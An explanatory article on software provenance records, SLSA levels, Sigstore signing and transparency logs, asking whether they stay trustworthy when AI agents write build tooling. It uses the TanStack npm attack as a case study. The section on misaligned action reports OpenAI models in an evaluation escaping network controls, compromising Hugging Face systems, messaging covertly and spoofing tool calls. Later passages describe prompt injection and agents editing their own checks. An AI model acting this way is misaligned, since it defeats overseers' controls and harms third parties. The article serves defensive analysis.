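# Can provenance records for AI-produced artifacts be trusted if AI builds the tooling?

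## What does a signed provenance record say?

Software provenance is information about where a piece of software came from and how it was made. An artifact is the finished digital product that users receive, such as a program, a package that other programmers build on, or a file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). An artifact's bytes show very little of its history, so many companies and open-source projects now publish a provenance record with it, which is a signed statement of the source code, build system and settings that produced it. People want such records partly because of attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, in which an intruder got into the build platform and made it add malicious code during each build.

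Every provenance record depends on software, including compilers, build scripts and signing services. AI agents (AI models that edit files and run commands with little supervision) now help write these tools. Whether a record is still useful depends first on what it guaranteed before agents were involved, which is less than the word "provenance" suggests.

### One package from source to user

This section uses the example of logtrim, an invented package that contains a small program for shortening log files. Its maintainer, Mara, writes it in C and keeps the source code in a git repository on a public hosting site. Git stores the code's history as a chain of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the code, and git computes its identifier from the contents. When Mara thinks version 2.4 is ready, she marks the current commit with the tag v2.4.

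The tag starts a build, which runs on a build platform rather than on Mara's laptop. A build platform is a service, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build, that turns source code into an artifact and usually issues the provenance record too. The platform reads the continuous integration (CI) configuration, the files in Mara's repository that specify what to run, when, and with which permissions. It then starts a fresh machine, fetches the tagged commit, and downloads a compression library that logtrim needs. Finally, it runs a compiler, which translates the C code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that almost nobody reads before running it.

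Next, the platform's control plane writes and signs the provenance record. This is the part of the platform that schedules builds, and Mara's build steps should have no way to reach it. The control plane may also enter the signature in a transparency log, a public list whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed. The binary and the record go to a package registry. A system administrator, Tomas, downloads both, and a verifying program on his machine compares them before he installs anything.

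### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 characters. A digest can stand in for the file because the same file always yields the same digest, changing one letter yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest.

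A checksum alone verifies the content of a file but not who published it, as Kalu and Davis (2025) point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*. If an intruder replaces both the binary on the registry and the digest printed next to it, Tomas's comparison still succeeds.

A digital signature ties a message to a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing combines the private key with the digest of a message *m* to produce a signature *s*. Anyone can then compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which accepts only if someone with the private key signed exactly that *m*. Kalu and Davis call the resulting properties integrity (nobody has changed the content) and authenticity (the content comes from the claimed publisher). Verification does not establish whether the platform was the only one to hold the key, or whether the message was correct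 when the platform signed it.

### The record, field by field

A provenance record is a kind of attestation, meaning a signed, machine-readable claim about an artifact. Another kind might hold the results of a vulnerability scan. The documentation of DevGuard, a software-security tool, compares the usual construction to a letter in an envelope. The envelope holds the payload (the letter), a label for the payload's type, and one or more signatures. Checking the envelope does not assess the letter's contents.

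The letter is a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for describing the steps of a software supply chain. It has four fields under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*. The field `_type` gives the version of the format, `subject` lists the artifacts that the claim covers, `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, and `predicate` contains the claim itself. For build records the predicate usually follows the format of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification that grades how builds and source are protected. Simplified, the record for logtrim might look like this:

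```
_type                   in-toto statement, v1
subject                 logtrim-2.4-linux, sha256 9c41...e07b
predicateType           SLSA provenance, v1
predicate
  buildType             run a workflow file from a repository
  externalParameters    repository mara/logtrim, ref v2.4,
                        workflow release.yml
  resolvedDependencies  mara/logtrim at git commit 5be0...12ad
  builder.id            the platform's hosted Linux machines
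  startedOn             3 November 2026, 14:07
```

Software matches the subject only by digest, so the record still covers the file if Tomas renames it. It doesn't cover a different file with the old name.

`buildType` identifies the template that the build followed, and `externalParameters` holds whatever Mara, or anyone with her access, could choose when starting it. The SLSA provenance format treats those choices as untrusted, so the record has to include them and somebody downstream has to check them. This field would expose a build from the wrong repository. SLSA gives the example of The Great Suspender, a browser extension for which an attacker published software that did not come from its supposed source. A proper record would have listed the source actually used. An optional field, `internalParameters`, holds settings that the platform chooses. Nobody needs to verify those, because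 whoever accepts the record already trusts the platform.

The `resolvedDependencies` field lists the source commit, which identifies one exact state of the code even if Mara moves the tag v2.4 to another commit next week. The commit also fixes the CI configuration, because release.yml is in the same repository. SLSA counts build tools as dependencies, so a compiler that the build downloads belongs in this list too, but completeness is only "best effort" even at the highest level. The record above would therefore pass even though it mentions neither the compiler nor the compression library.

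The single line `builder.id` stands for the whole trusted base, which is everything whose integrity the guarantee depends on. The SLSA format includes the hardware and the people who run the service, along with the software. A compiler preinstalled on the platform's machines is presumably included too. SLSA's *PROVENANCE FORMAT*, a page about the project's own record generator for GitHub, gives an example in an older version of the format, where `builder.id` is the address of one workflow file at version v0.0.1. The builder in that case is itself code that somebody wrote and may revise.

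Even at its top level, SLSA lets the platform accept the subject's digest from the user's build steps without computing it. Requiring the platform to compute the digest would gain little, since a dishonest build step could copy a file from elsewhere into its output folder. The record therefore supports the claim that a build from this commit, on this platform, output this file, but it doesn't show that the file is a faithful translation of the source.

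Tomas's verifying program checks the signature against the platform's public key. It accepts only fixed pairs of signer and builder; for example, GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build. It hashes the download and compares the result with the subject. Then it compares the repository and the builder with what Tomas, or the registry acting for him, expects for logtrim. That expectation has to come from outside the record, because otherwise a valid record of a build from a stranger's copy of the repository would pass these checks.

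When all of this is in place, provenance checks can stop real attacks. In the Codecov incident, which SLSA also lists, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location where users downloaded the tool. The attacker did not need to change the source or the build, but checking the file's provenance would have shown that it did not come from the expected build.

### Build Levels and their exclusions

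SLSA grades builds on a ladder. Level 0 means no guarantees, and version 1.2 of the specification defines three levels above it.

| Build Level | Requirement | Main protection | Effort to forge a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
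| 3 | The platform is hardened: it isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from them | Tampering during the build | A vulnerability beyond most adversaries |

Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 is the difficult step because it usually requires significant changes to the platform. Even then, Level 3 ensures only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". The platform doesn't have to stop a producer from running a risky build. Mara's build could run half its work on a machine outside the platform's boundary and still qualify for Level 3.

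SLSA documents its other limits. A level doesn't measure code quality, so logtrim could reach Level 3 and still have many bugs. SLSA also doesn't address producers who ship malicious software on purpose, although it can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation that users otherwise trust. If Mara is the attacker, the record will correctly trace the malware to her repository.

A level also covers only a single artifact, not its dependencies, so logtrim can be at Level 3 while the compression library inside it has no record at all. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that if a level required the same level of every dependency, work would have to start at the beginning of the supply chain, and nobody further down could make progress until it was done. Users can instead apply the checks to each dependency in turn. In the event-stream case, an attacker who controlled an innocuous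 dependency published a malicious version of it with no matching change in the source, and according to SLSA, checks at every step would have prevented that. But users can only check the dependencies that the records list, and the "best effort" clause means that list may be incomplete.

### Authentic, true, safe

Problems with provenance are easier to see when we separate three claims: that the record is authentic, that the record is true, and that the artifact is safe. People often treat a green tick next to a package as one fact covering all three.

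Authenticity is what the signature establishes. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, draw the line sharply: a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced this payload and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the claims in the payload are true, or that the payload includes every relevant fact. The SolarWinds intruder sat inside the build platform. A platform in that condition could sign, with its genuine key, a record that lists the correct commit and omits the code that the intruder added. (The reverse can happen too. An unsigned Level 1 record may be accurate in every line, and Tomas would have no way to tell.)

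A true record does not make an artifact safe. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, a contractor with access to the repository committed code that redirected funds to the contractor. A provenance record for that build would have been correct. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) makes the same distinction for software that agents produce. A signed SLSA attestation may establish how a build happened, but readers should not take it as proof that the software meets its requirements, that a human with authority approved it, or that the system is safe. A true record does narrow the search. Anyone who wants to know whether logtrim 2.4 is safe can read commit 5be0...12ad with some confidence that the release was built from it.

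### How much code AI writes

The published figures count different things. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and that engineers approve it. The share had been 50% the previous fall and, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), 25% in 2024. These figures exclude any older code Google still runs. Kainan and Hershman warn against comparing the 75% figure with a statement by Microsoft's chief executive a year earlier that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories. Microsoft's figure describes the code in those repositories, not just new code.

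Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude authored more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder reported over 90% in a headline, but the article itself gives the 80% figure for the production codebase.

Evidence from outside the AI companies is weaker, and no one has measured AI's share of code across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, of 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The figure is self-reported and includes code that AI helped with but did not write.

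On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) in September 2026, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). These agent-started pull requests numbered 110 million, roughly six times the March count. The figures cover only who started the draft, which a person may have later rewritten or rejected. Overall activity is also growing. Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) reports 17.9 billion pushes of code to the site this year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

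None of these counts separates build files, compilers or signing tools from ordinary code. A company that merges mostly AI-written code presumably merges AI-written build scripts too, but the numbers don't show how many.

### Where the agents enter the chain

Suppose Mara hands most of the work on logtrim to an agent, starting with the C code. The provenance record looks exactly as before, because git computes a commit's identifier the same way whoever wrote the code. But the SLSA specification defines source as something that persons directly authored or reviewed, and the record traces nothing further back than the source. Code that an agent wrote and no person read doesn't fit the definition, and the build record has no field that would show that (version 1.2 has separate rules for source). Kainan and Hershman observe that the commit also doesn't identify the model, tools or servers behind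 a change.

Then the agent edits release.yml. A few lines in that file specify which compiler the build downloads and what the build may access. The record points to the file and the commit pins down its exact contents, so Tomas could read it, though he probably won't.

An agent might also have worked on the compiler, and AI-written compilers already exist. A fault in the compiler can reach every program it translates, yet the record may not list the compiler. If an agent helped write the control plane or the signing service, the record covers those components with the single line `builder.id`, which doesn't mention the agent's work. If an agent wrote the verifying program on Tomas's machine, the record for logtrim contains nothing about that program. In roughly this order, the record contains less about each component, and a single fault in the component would do more damage.

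### Error, manipulation and misaligned action

An agent can put something harmful into any of these places by honest mistake, such as giving the release job broader permissions than it needs. Human engineers often make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change by Claude would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. Such a review is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

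Manipulation differs because an outsider influences what the agent does. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent will read, such as a bug report or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A malicious tool that the agent calls can have a similar effect. According to Kainan and Hershman, either can change the outcome without leaving a mark in the diff, the line-by-line comparison that a reviewer sees.

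In misaligned action, an agent pursues something its operators did not ask for, with no outsider involved. In the best-documented case so far, which Kainan and Hershman recount, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, reached shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. OpenAI described the behaviour as misaligned with the assigned tasks. Independent reviewers counted roughly 1,200 agents that had traded messages against the rules of the evaluation, and they found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents passed their messages through an internal installation of Artifactory, which stores build artifacts and is made by JFrog, Kainan and Hershman's employer. The agents misused supply-chain infrastructure and compromised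 a distributor of artifacts, and some of them faked part of the trace of their own work, though none of this was an attack on provenance records.

The choice of defences depends on whether a fault comes from an honest mistake, an outsider or a misaligned agent. An honest mistake can occur almost anywhere, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it. An outsider chooses the target and can try the same planted text on every project that uses the same agent. A misaligned agent may have written some of the project's tests, and could in principle choose a change that passes them. The provenance record doesn't help distinguish these cases. As long as the fault is in the source or the CI configuration, the record accurately shows Mara's repository, Mara's commit and the usual builder in all three.

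### The circular dependence

If the build platform or the signing software is faulty, even that much is in doubt. The same tools produce both the build and the record people use to check it. A faulty control plane can build logtrim wrongly and then write a record that names the right commit and builder, and the record's signature will still verify.

An older version of the SLSA record format states that "there is no option but to trust the builder". The current version of SLSA accepts this as a design principle. Since some trusted base is unavoidable, it makes sense to rely on a small number of platforms, harden those through intensive manual work, and let software check the many artifacts they produce. This works well as long as the hardening succeeds, but one fault in a shared platform reaches every project that builds there.

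Tomas might ask for a provenance record of the control plane itself. But a build platform produced that record too, quite possibly an earlier version of the same one, using a compiler built by an earlier compiler. His verifying program is also an artifact, and he would need another verifier to check its record. Each new record raises the same question about another tool. The chain has to end at a tool that people either take on trust or test without relying on the tools in question, for example by repeating the build on somebody else's machines.

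## What do signatures guarantee if the build or the signer is faulty?

In May 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for web applications, with provenance records that the usual checks would have accepted. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Each one searched the computer that installed it for passwords and access keys. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. According to the SLSA project's analysis, this worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

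### A genuine build with an intruder inside

TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) traces the attack to three weaknesses, all of them necessary. One of the project's workflows measured how proposed changes would affect the size of the software, and to do this it ran code from outsiders' pull requests as if it were the project's own. That workflow shared a cache with the release workflow. (A cache stores files from earlier builds so that later builds don't have to fetch or compile them again.) The attacker's code left tampered files in the cache, and the next release build used them. This let the attacker run code inside a genuine release build and take the token that the build uses to prove its identity. The attacker then published the packages with that token, without stealing an npm password or altering the release workflow.

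Whoever wrote the size-measuring workflow saw part of the danger and put the outsiders' code in a separate job with read-only permissions, with a comment explaining why. But on GitHub Actions those permissions don't restrict writes to the cache, so the job could still change it. A reviewer would have had to know this already, because nothing in the file reveals it. An AI agent could easily write the same file, including the comment.

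The weakness was known before the attack. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), published two weeks earlier, describes a previous case in which attackers tampered with a cache and put a cryptocurrency miner into two releases of the Python package ultralytics. GitHub's documentation had warned about the risky kind of workflow since 2021. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout step that blocks common forms of the mistake. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has switched off its shared caches.

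The attacker's commit also had an invented author, "claude", with an email address that imitated Anthropic's model. Git accepts whatever author name the committer types, so a name like this is poor evidence of whether an AI system wrote a commit.

### What the usual checks would have missed

The malicious packages came with records that correctly listed GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, TanStack's router repository as the source, and release.yml on the main branch as the workflow. A verifying program that required those values would have accepted all 84 malicious versions. Such checks catch packages from a stranger's repository or an unusual pipeline. These packages came from TanStack's usual pipeline, so stricter requirements for those fields would not have helped.

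The packages came from release runs that had failed, which was a visible sign of the attack outside the records. In both runs, the malware broke TanStack's tests, so the release workflow skipped its publishing step and ended with the status "failure". The attacker's code had instead published the packages directly to npm while the workflow was still running. A program could easily detect a failed run that published something, but standard SLSA verification tools don't check a run's status.

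SLSA estimates that an alert on such runs would have caught the attack within minutes and could have shortened the exposure by hours. The estimate of hours seems optimistic. The first run ended at 19:20:47 and the second batch of packages reached npm at 19:26:14, so an automatic alert would have left about five and a half minutes to stop that batch. Outside researchers reported the problem at about 19:50 anyway. Much of the remaining delay came from an npm rule that prevents maintainers from withdrawing a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove the files.

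The alert would also depend on the attacker being careless. TanStack's post-mortem lists the broken tests under luck and says that a more careful attacker could have published silently for hours longer. TanStack had no alerts of its own for new releases and did not require anyone to approve each release.

### The argument over Level 3

Several reports said the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* attributes this claim to the security company StepSecurity, which added that provenance shows which pipeline made an artifact, not whether the pipeline behaved as intended. SLSA agrees about this limit of provenance but rejects the Level 3 label. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require the platform to isolate builds from each other, and SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would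 have blocked this route of attack.

This answer benefits SLSA, since it protects the reputation of its highest level. It is still the better reading of the rules, because the specification names cache poisoning among the threats that a Level 3 platform has to prevent. The mislabelling is understandable, though, because a provenance record has no field for the level. The verifying program looks the level up in a table where somebody has entered how far to trust each builder. In an example table in the SLSA specification, the verifier trusts one builder only up to Level 2, although that builder claims Level 3.

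Level 3 has five rules on isolation, and the TanStack build broke three of them.

The first of these is that no build may put false entries into a cache that another build uses. Under the specification's test, a build's output must be identical whether or not it uses the cache. If Mara's release build takes a compiled copy of the compression library from a cache, the platform has to guarantee that a fresh build of the library would have given the same file. Many caches label each entry with a digest of its inputs. This is good practice, but it isn't enough if any build can write to the cache, because a build could store a tampered file under a correct label. The specification therefore allows only the control plane to write entries, unless each entry has its own Level 3 provenance.

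A build must also have no access to the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. In the TanStack case, the secret was an identity token, which let anyone who had it obtain a valid signature.

Finally, no build may influence the environment of a later one. Platforms usually meet this rule by starting each build on a fresh machine. This gives little protection if the machine then loads files that an untrusted build left in a shared cache.

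### What a Level 3 platform would still allow

A platform that follows all five rules will run Mara's release.yml as written, whatever the file contains. SLSA does not assess whether a workflow has safe triggers or more permissions than it needs, so no Build Level covers the mistake that let outsiders' code into TanStack's project. Proper isolation would have kept that code away from the release build, but the code could still have stolen any other credentials within its reach.

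Trust also shifts to new people. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that somebody else maintains instead of writing its own. This is an improvement because users no longer have to trust each project's release file. But whoever maintains the shared workflow can affect the builds of every project that calls it. If that maintainer is an AI agent, or a person who approves an agent's edits without reading them closely, one bad setting could affect all of those projects, and their records would still name the expected builder.

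The SLSA specification classifies attackers by their access. Contributors can propose changes and run their own builds. Maintainers can change the project's source and configuration. Platform administrators can run code on the platform and access its signing secrets, and Level 3 explicitly does not cover a malicious platform administrator. An agent that edits release.yml has roughly a maintainer's access, while an agent that writes code for the control plane may have close to an administrator's.

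SLSA lists questions that users should ask about a platform and its administrators. They include how many employees could influence a build or its provenance, whether sensitive actions need a second person's approval, and where the control plane's own software comes from. The platform's operator may answer these itself or hire an outside auditor. The sample questions are about employees, so an operator whose AI agents have the same access would need to extend them to cover the agents.

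### Signing without a long-lived key

The stolen token mattered because of the way npm packages get their signatures. In the traditional arrangement, Mara would keep one private key for years, and anyone who copied it could sign as her until she noticed. Sigstore, an open-source signing service that both npm and the Python registry PyPI support, does away with the long-lived key. For logtrim it would work like this:

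1. GitHub gives the running build an identity token, which is a signed statement that this job is release.yml in the repository mara/logtrim.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the identity. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
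4. The signing program signs the provenance record and discards the private key.
5. The signature, the certificate and the artifact's digest go into Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns a signed time.

The certificate will probably have expired by the time Tomas installs logtrim, but his program can use the signed time to confirm that the certificate was valid when the build used it.

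Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that a valid signature guarantees only that the signer logged in under a given identity at a given time. The signer may have had no right to log in, and may have signed something that nobody should have signed.

This design removes the key that a thief could use for years, but it makes a compromise of the running build more serious. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that some developers called npm's use of identity tokens a double-edged sword, since a compromised workflow can obtain the right to publish every package linked to its repository. That is why the attack compromised 42 packages at once. TanStack has considered going back to short-lived npm passwords, with a person again reviewing each release before it reaches the registry.

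### Root keys in several hands

Tomas's verifying program needs the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor. An attacker who replaced those keys on Tomas's machine could impersonate all of Sigstore and sign anything. Sigstore therefore distributes its keys through The Update Framework (TUF), a set of protocols for delivering software and keys securely. People at different companies and academic institutions keep five root keys offline, and new top-level keys need signatures from three of the five.

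Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting each of the five root keys, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, so the chance of getting at least three is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000. This figure depends heavily on independence. If all five keyholders used the same signing program and an agent had introduced a flaw into it, that flaw could expose all five keys. The chance of an attacker getting at least three would then be about the chance of such a flaw.

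The root keys also let Sigstore recover if somebody takes over Fulcio. The keyholders can revoke Fulcio's key from a particular date, and signatures from before that date stay valid. If an attacker takes three root keys, outsiders might notice, but Sigstore concedes that its administrators could not recover without control of the root.

### How a transparency log works

A database of signatures would be of limited use if its operator could quietly edit it. Transparency logs such as Rekor get around this with a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. Take a log with four entries, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and let H be the hash function:

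```
left  = H( H(a), H(b) )
right = H( H(c), H(d) )
root  = H( left, right )
```

Changing any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root. The operator regularly signs and publishes the current root, which commits the operator to the log's entire contents.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. Suppose *c* is the entry for logtrim. The log sends Tomas's program two hashes, H(*d*) and `left`. The program hashes *c*, combines the result with H(*d*) to get `right`, then combines `left` with `right` and compares the result with the signed root. Hash functions make it practically impossible for an entry that isn't in the log to produce the same root.

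Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash. A log with 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, has 30 levels, so an inclusion proof takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Tomas could also check the entry by downloading the hash of every entry in the log, about 34 gigabytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log above grows from four entries to eight. The new root is H(`old root`, `new half`), where `new half` is the combined hash of the four added entries. The log sends `new half`, and anyone who kept the old root can recompute the new root and compare it with the one the log published. If the operator had changed or deleted one of the first four entries, the two roots would not match. For most pairs of log sizes, the proof needs more than one hash, but it stays short for the same reason an inclusion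 proof does.

Neither proof catches an operator who keeps two versions of the log and lets each grow properly. Mara could be looking at a version with no forged logtrim entry while Tomas's program receives a valid proof from the other. Outside parties called witnesses guard against this. Each witness follows the log, checks every new root against the last one it saw, and confirms the new root if the two are consistent. If Tomas's program accepts only roots that several independent witnesses have confirmed, an operator with two versions must also deceive or recruit those witnesses. The current version of Sigstore's log has witnessing built in, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*.

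Even a correctly run log will accept a malicious entry. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that the log is valuable because people can watch it for entries they did not expect. The security company has been working on rekor-monitor, which alerts maintainers when a signature appears under their identity. This would have been of mixed use to TanStack, because the malicious packages had the same identity as every genuine release. An alert would have helped only if somebody knew that no release was due that evening.

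### Which faults outsiders could notice

Sigstore's threat model describes what an attacker could do with each part of the service. Most of this also applies when a part is seriously faulty rather than compromised, for example because an agent wrote it badly. The first four rows below draw on that threat model, and the others follow from how signing works.

| Faulty part | Possible result | Could outsiders notice? |
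|---|---|---|
| Identity provider or certificate authority | A stranger gets a certificate for Mara's identity | Yes, if Mara watches the certificate log |
| Transparency log | Entries disappear, or users see different versions | Yes, if monitors or witnesses compare roots |
| The log's clock | An expired certificate seems valid | Difficult if the error is small |
| Log and all its monitors | Entries disappear, or users see different versions | No |
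| Signing program | It signs the digest of the wrong file | Yes, because verification fails |
| Signing program | It leaks the one-use private key | Not from the log |
| Build platform | It signs a false record under the right identity | Not unless someone repeats the build |
| Verifying program | It skips a check | No |

Outsiders can most easily detect faults that leave something unusual in public view, such as a certificate that Mara never requested, which she can spot if she looks. A false record from the usual builder looks like any other release. Outsiders can't see that the key has leaked either, but the short-lived certificate limits the harm because a signature made with that key must also have a logged time within the certificate's lifetime.

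Two of the answers in the table start with "yes, if", and the condition may not hold. Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio doesn't monitor its own certificate log and leaves this to users. If no third party monitors it, misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may go undetected. Maintainers who do monitor may well all run rekor-monitor, in which case a fault in that program could stop all their alerts at once.

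Detection also comes after the damage has begun. The malicious TanStack packages were public for about half an hour before anyone reported them, and they collected credentials as soon as people installed them. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

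### The verifying program

All these protections depend on a program at the user's end that refuses bad packages. A thief with a stolen token could sign something and leave it out of the Rekor log, although NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, a guide for the company's developers, describes the log as recording every signature of this kind so that none can be hidden. An unlogged signature is worthless only because a proper verifying program rejects anything without a log entry. If an agent removed that check from Tomas's program, perhaps to fix a stuck installation, he would lose most of the log's benefit even though Sigstore itself was working perfectly.

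Besides the signature, the digest and Tomas's expectations, the program has to correctly check the certificate, the identity in it, both logs and the signed time. The SLSA specification says the program should also reject any external parameter it doesn't recognise, as a precaution.

If the program wrongly rejects a good package, the installation stops and Tomas complains, but if it wrongly accepts a bad one, he sees the usual green tick. Nearly all packages are genuine, so a program that accepted everything could appear to work correctly for years. Tests that contain only valid signatures won't expose this fault either, so somebody has to give the program forged and damaged signatures and check that it rejects them. Sigstore maintains a shared test suite for people who write such programs, and its *Rekor v2 GA* announced a new version that covers the redesigned log.

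Outside monitoring can't fill the gap, because the verifying program runs on Tomas's own machine and publishes nothing about what it accepted. The program matters more when there are more intermediaries between the publisher and the user. Many companies fetch packages through a proxy that stores copies from the public registries. Kalu and Davis point out that a signature stays with a package after it leaves the registry, but the registry's own protections don't. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the OpenAI models that got around their controls in July 2026 compromised a proxy of this kind. If a compromised proxy served altered packages, the company would rely on the verifying programs on its own machines to reject them.

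Kalu and Davis also suggest that AI agents could check signatures automatically before they add a package to a project. This would help against impostor packages, which agents sometimes suggest or fetch. It works less well when the agent has permission to edit the verifying program or its table of trusted builders, because the agent could then change the check it is supposed to pass.

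## Can review and session records vouch for AI-written source?

The build record for logtrim 2.4 starts at a commit, so Tomas would need evidence from before the build to find out whether anyone had read an agent's code. That evidence could be a record of people reviewing the change or a log of what the agent did while writing it.

SLSA grades the first kind of evidence on a separate Source Track, with Levels 1 to 4. It describes this track as independent of the Build Track, so logtrim could have a well-protected build and poorly protected source, or the reverse.

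### Four levels for source

At Level 1, Mara only has to keep her code in a version control system such as git. At Level 2, the hosting site has to stop anyone from rewriting old commits or moving the tag v2.4. It also has to issue source provenance for each new commit, a tamper-resistant record of when the change arrived, who made it and which rules the site enforced. At Level 3, the site also enforces rules that the project has chosen, for example that the tests must pass before a change reaches the main branch. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a branch protected by such rules.

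SLSA's *Source* makes no claims about commits made before a project adopted a level. If an agent wrote release.yml last year and nobody read it, Mara could adopt Level 4 tomorrow and every later commit would still include the unread file, because reviewers only have to look at changes.

SLSA (2025) calls two-party review controversial and says the project had put off adding it to the track because members couldn't agree. The project brought it back because it is SLSA's strongest control against many kinds of source tampering. Large companies often enable it first, but small projects can find it very hard, so SLSA made it the top level and kept the first three levels within reach of people who work alone.

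Mara works alone, so she can't get past Level 3 without a second person. An AI agent would be the easiest colleague to find, so it matters a lot whether SLSA would count it as that second person.

### Who may approve a change to release.yml

An AI reviewer would not count as a "trusted person" under SLSA, which defines the term as "a human" whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Automation can at most be a "trusted robot", which acts in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and codebase "cannot be unilaterally influenced".

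Suppose Mara finds a second maintainer, Jonas, and an agent then writes a change to release.yml. Level 4 accepts the change if the uploader and the reviewer are two different trusted persons, or if two reviewers are. That gives the following results:

| Who uploads the change | Who approves it | Enough for Level 4? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, from its own account | Mara | No |
| The agent, from its own account | Mara and a second agent | No |
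| The agent, from its own account | Mara and Jonas | Yes |
| Mara, from her account | Jonas | Yes |
| The agent, with a robot exception | Nobody | Apparently yes |

The same code needs two human reviewers if the agent uploads it but only one if Mara does. This is presumably because people are expected to know what is in the code they upload, which is a weak assumption if Mara's agent wrote 600 lines while she was away. The rule also gives projects a reason to submit agents' work under people's names, which makes the history less useful to anyone who later wants to know what the agents changed.

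The last row comes from a clause in the two-party rule. An organisation may give a trusted robot a "perpetual exception" to a policy, and SLSA's example is a bot that merges changes without two-person review. So the exception can remove both reviewers. If Mara and Jonas grant it to their agent, the agent can rewrite the release file on its own, and logtrim stays at Level 4 under the rule as written.

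Elsewhere SLSA advises against this. Its *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft for the next version, recommends that two people review all changes, "even changes authored by robots", and that projects remove exceptions to their rules. The approved version 1.2 has the same wording. SLSA's example of a bad exception is a project that skips review for documentation, which lets an attacker submit a malicious program named help.md. Under the requirements, though, an organisation "MAY" grant the robot exception, so a project that uses it is following the rules.

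Tomas would have trouble finding out whether a robot merged the latest change to release.yml without review. The hosting site's source verification summary gives the level and perhaps a few extra properties. (The list of permitted values for the level stops at Level 3, probably because it dates from before SLSA added Level 4.) He would have to read the underlying source provenance, and SLSA lets each hosting site choose its own format for that.

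### Is a language model a trusted robot?

SLSA's examples of trusted robots are Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. Programs like these do one narrow job, and their code largely determines how they do it. If changing the code or taking over the robot's account requires more than one person, one person can't easily make the robot misbehave.

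Attackers impersonate even ordinary bots. A keynote by Enck (2026) lists fake Dependabot pull requests among the attacks already happening. An exception for Dependabot therefore has to depend on an authenticated account rather than the author name in a commit.

Protecting the code of a language-model agent is not enough. Such an agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. If nobody can change the harness, the model's weights or the agent's account without a second person's consent, the agent satisfies SLSA's condition as written. But a stranger who plants an instruction in a bug report may still change what the agent does to release.yml, without tampering with the agent's identity or codebase.

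A stricter reading would cover everything that steers the agent, and few coding agents would pass. Mara can rewrite her own prompt at any time, and the model's provider may be able to replace the model without changing its name. A general coding agent also doesn't fit easily into "explicitly defined contexts", since people use it because it can do many different jobs. Calling such an agent a trusted robot seems merely formal, because the purpose of Level 4 is to prevent one actor from changing the software alone.

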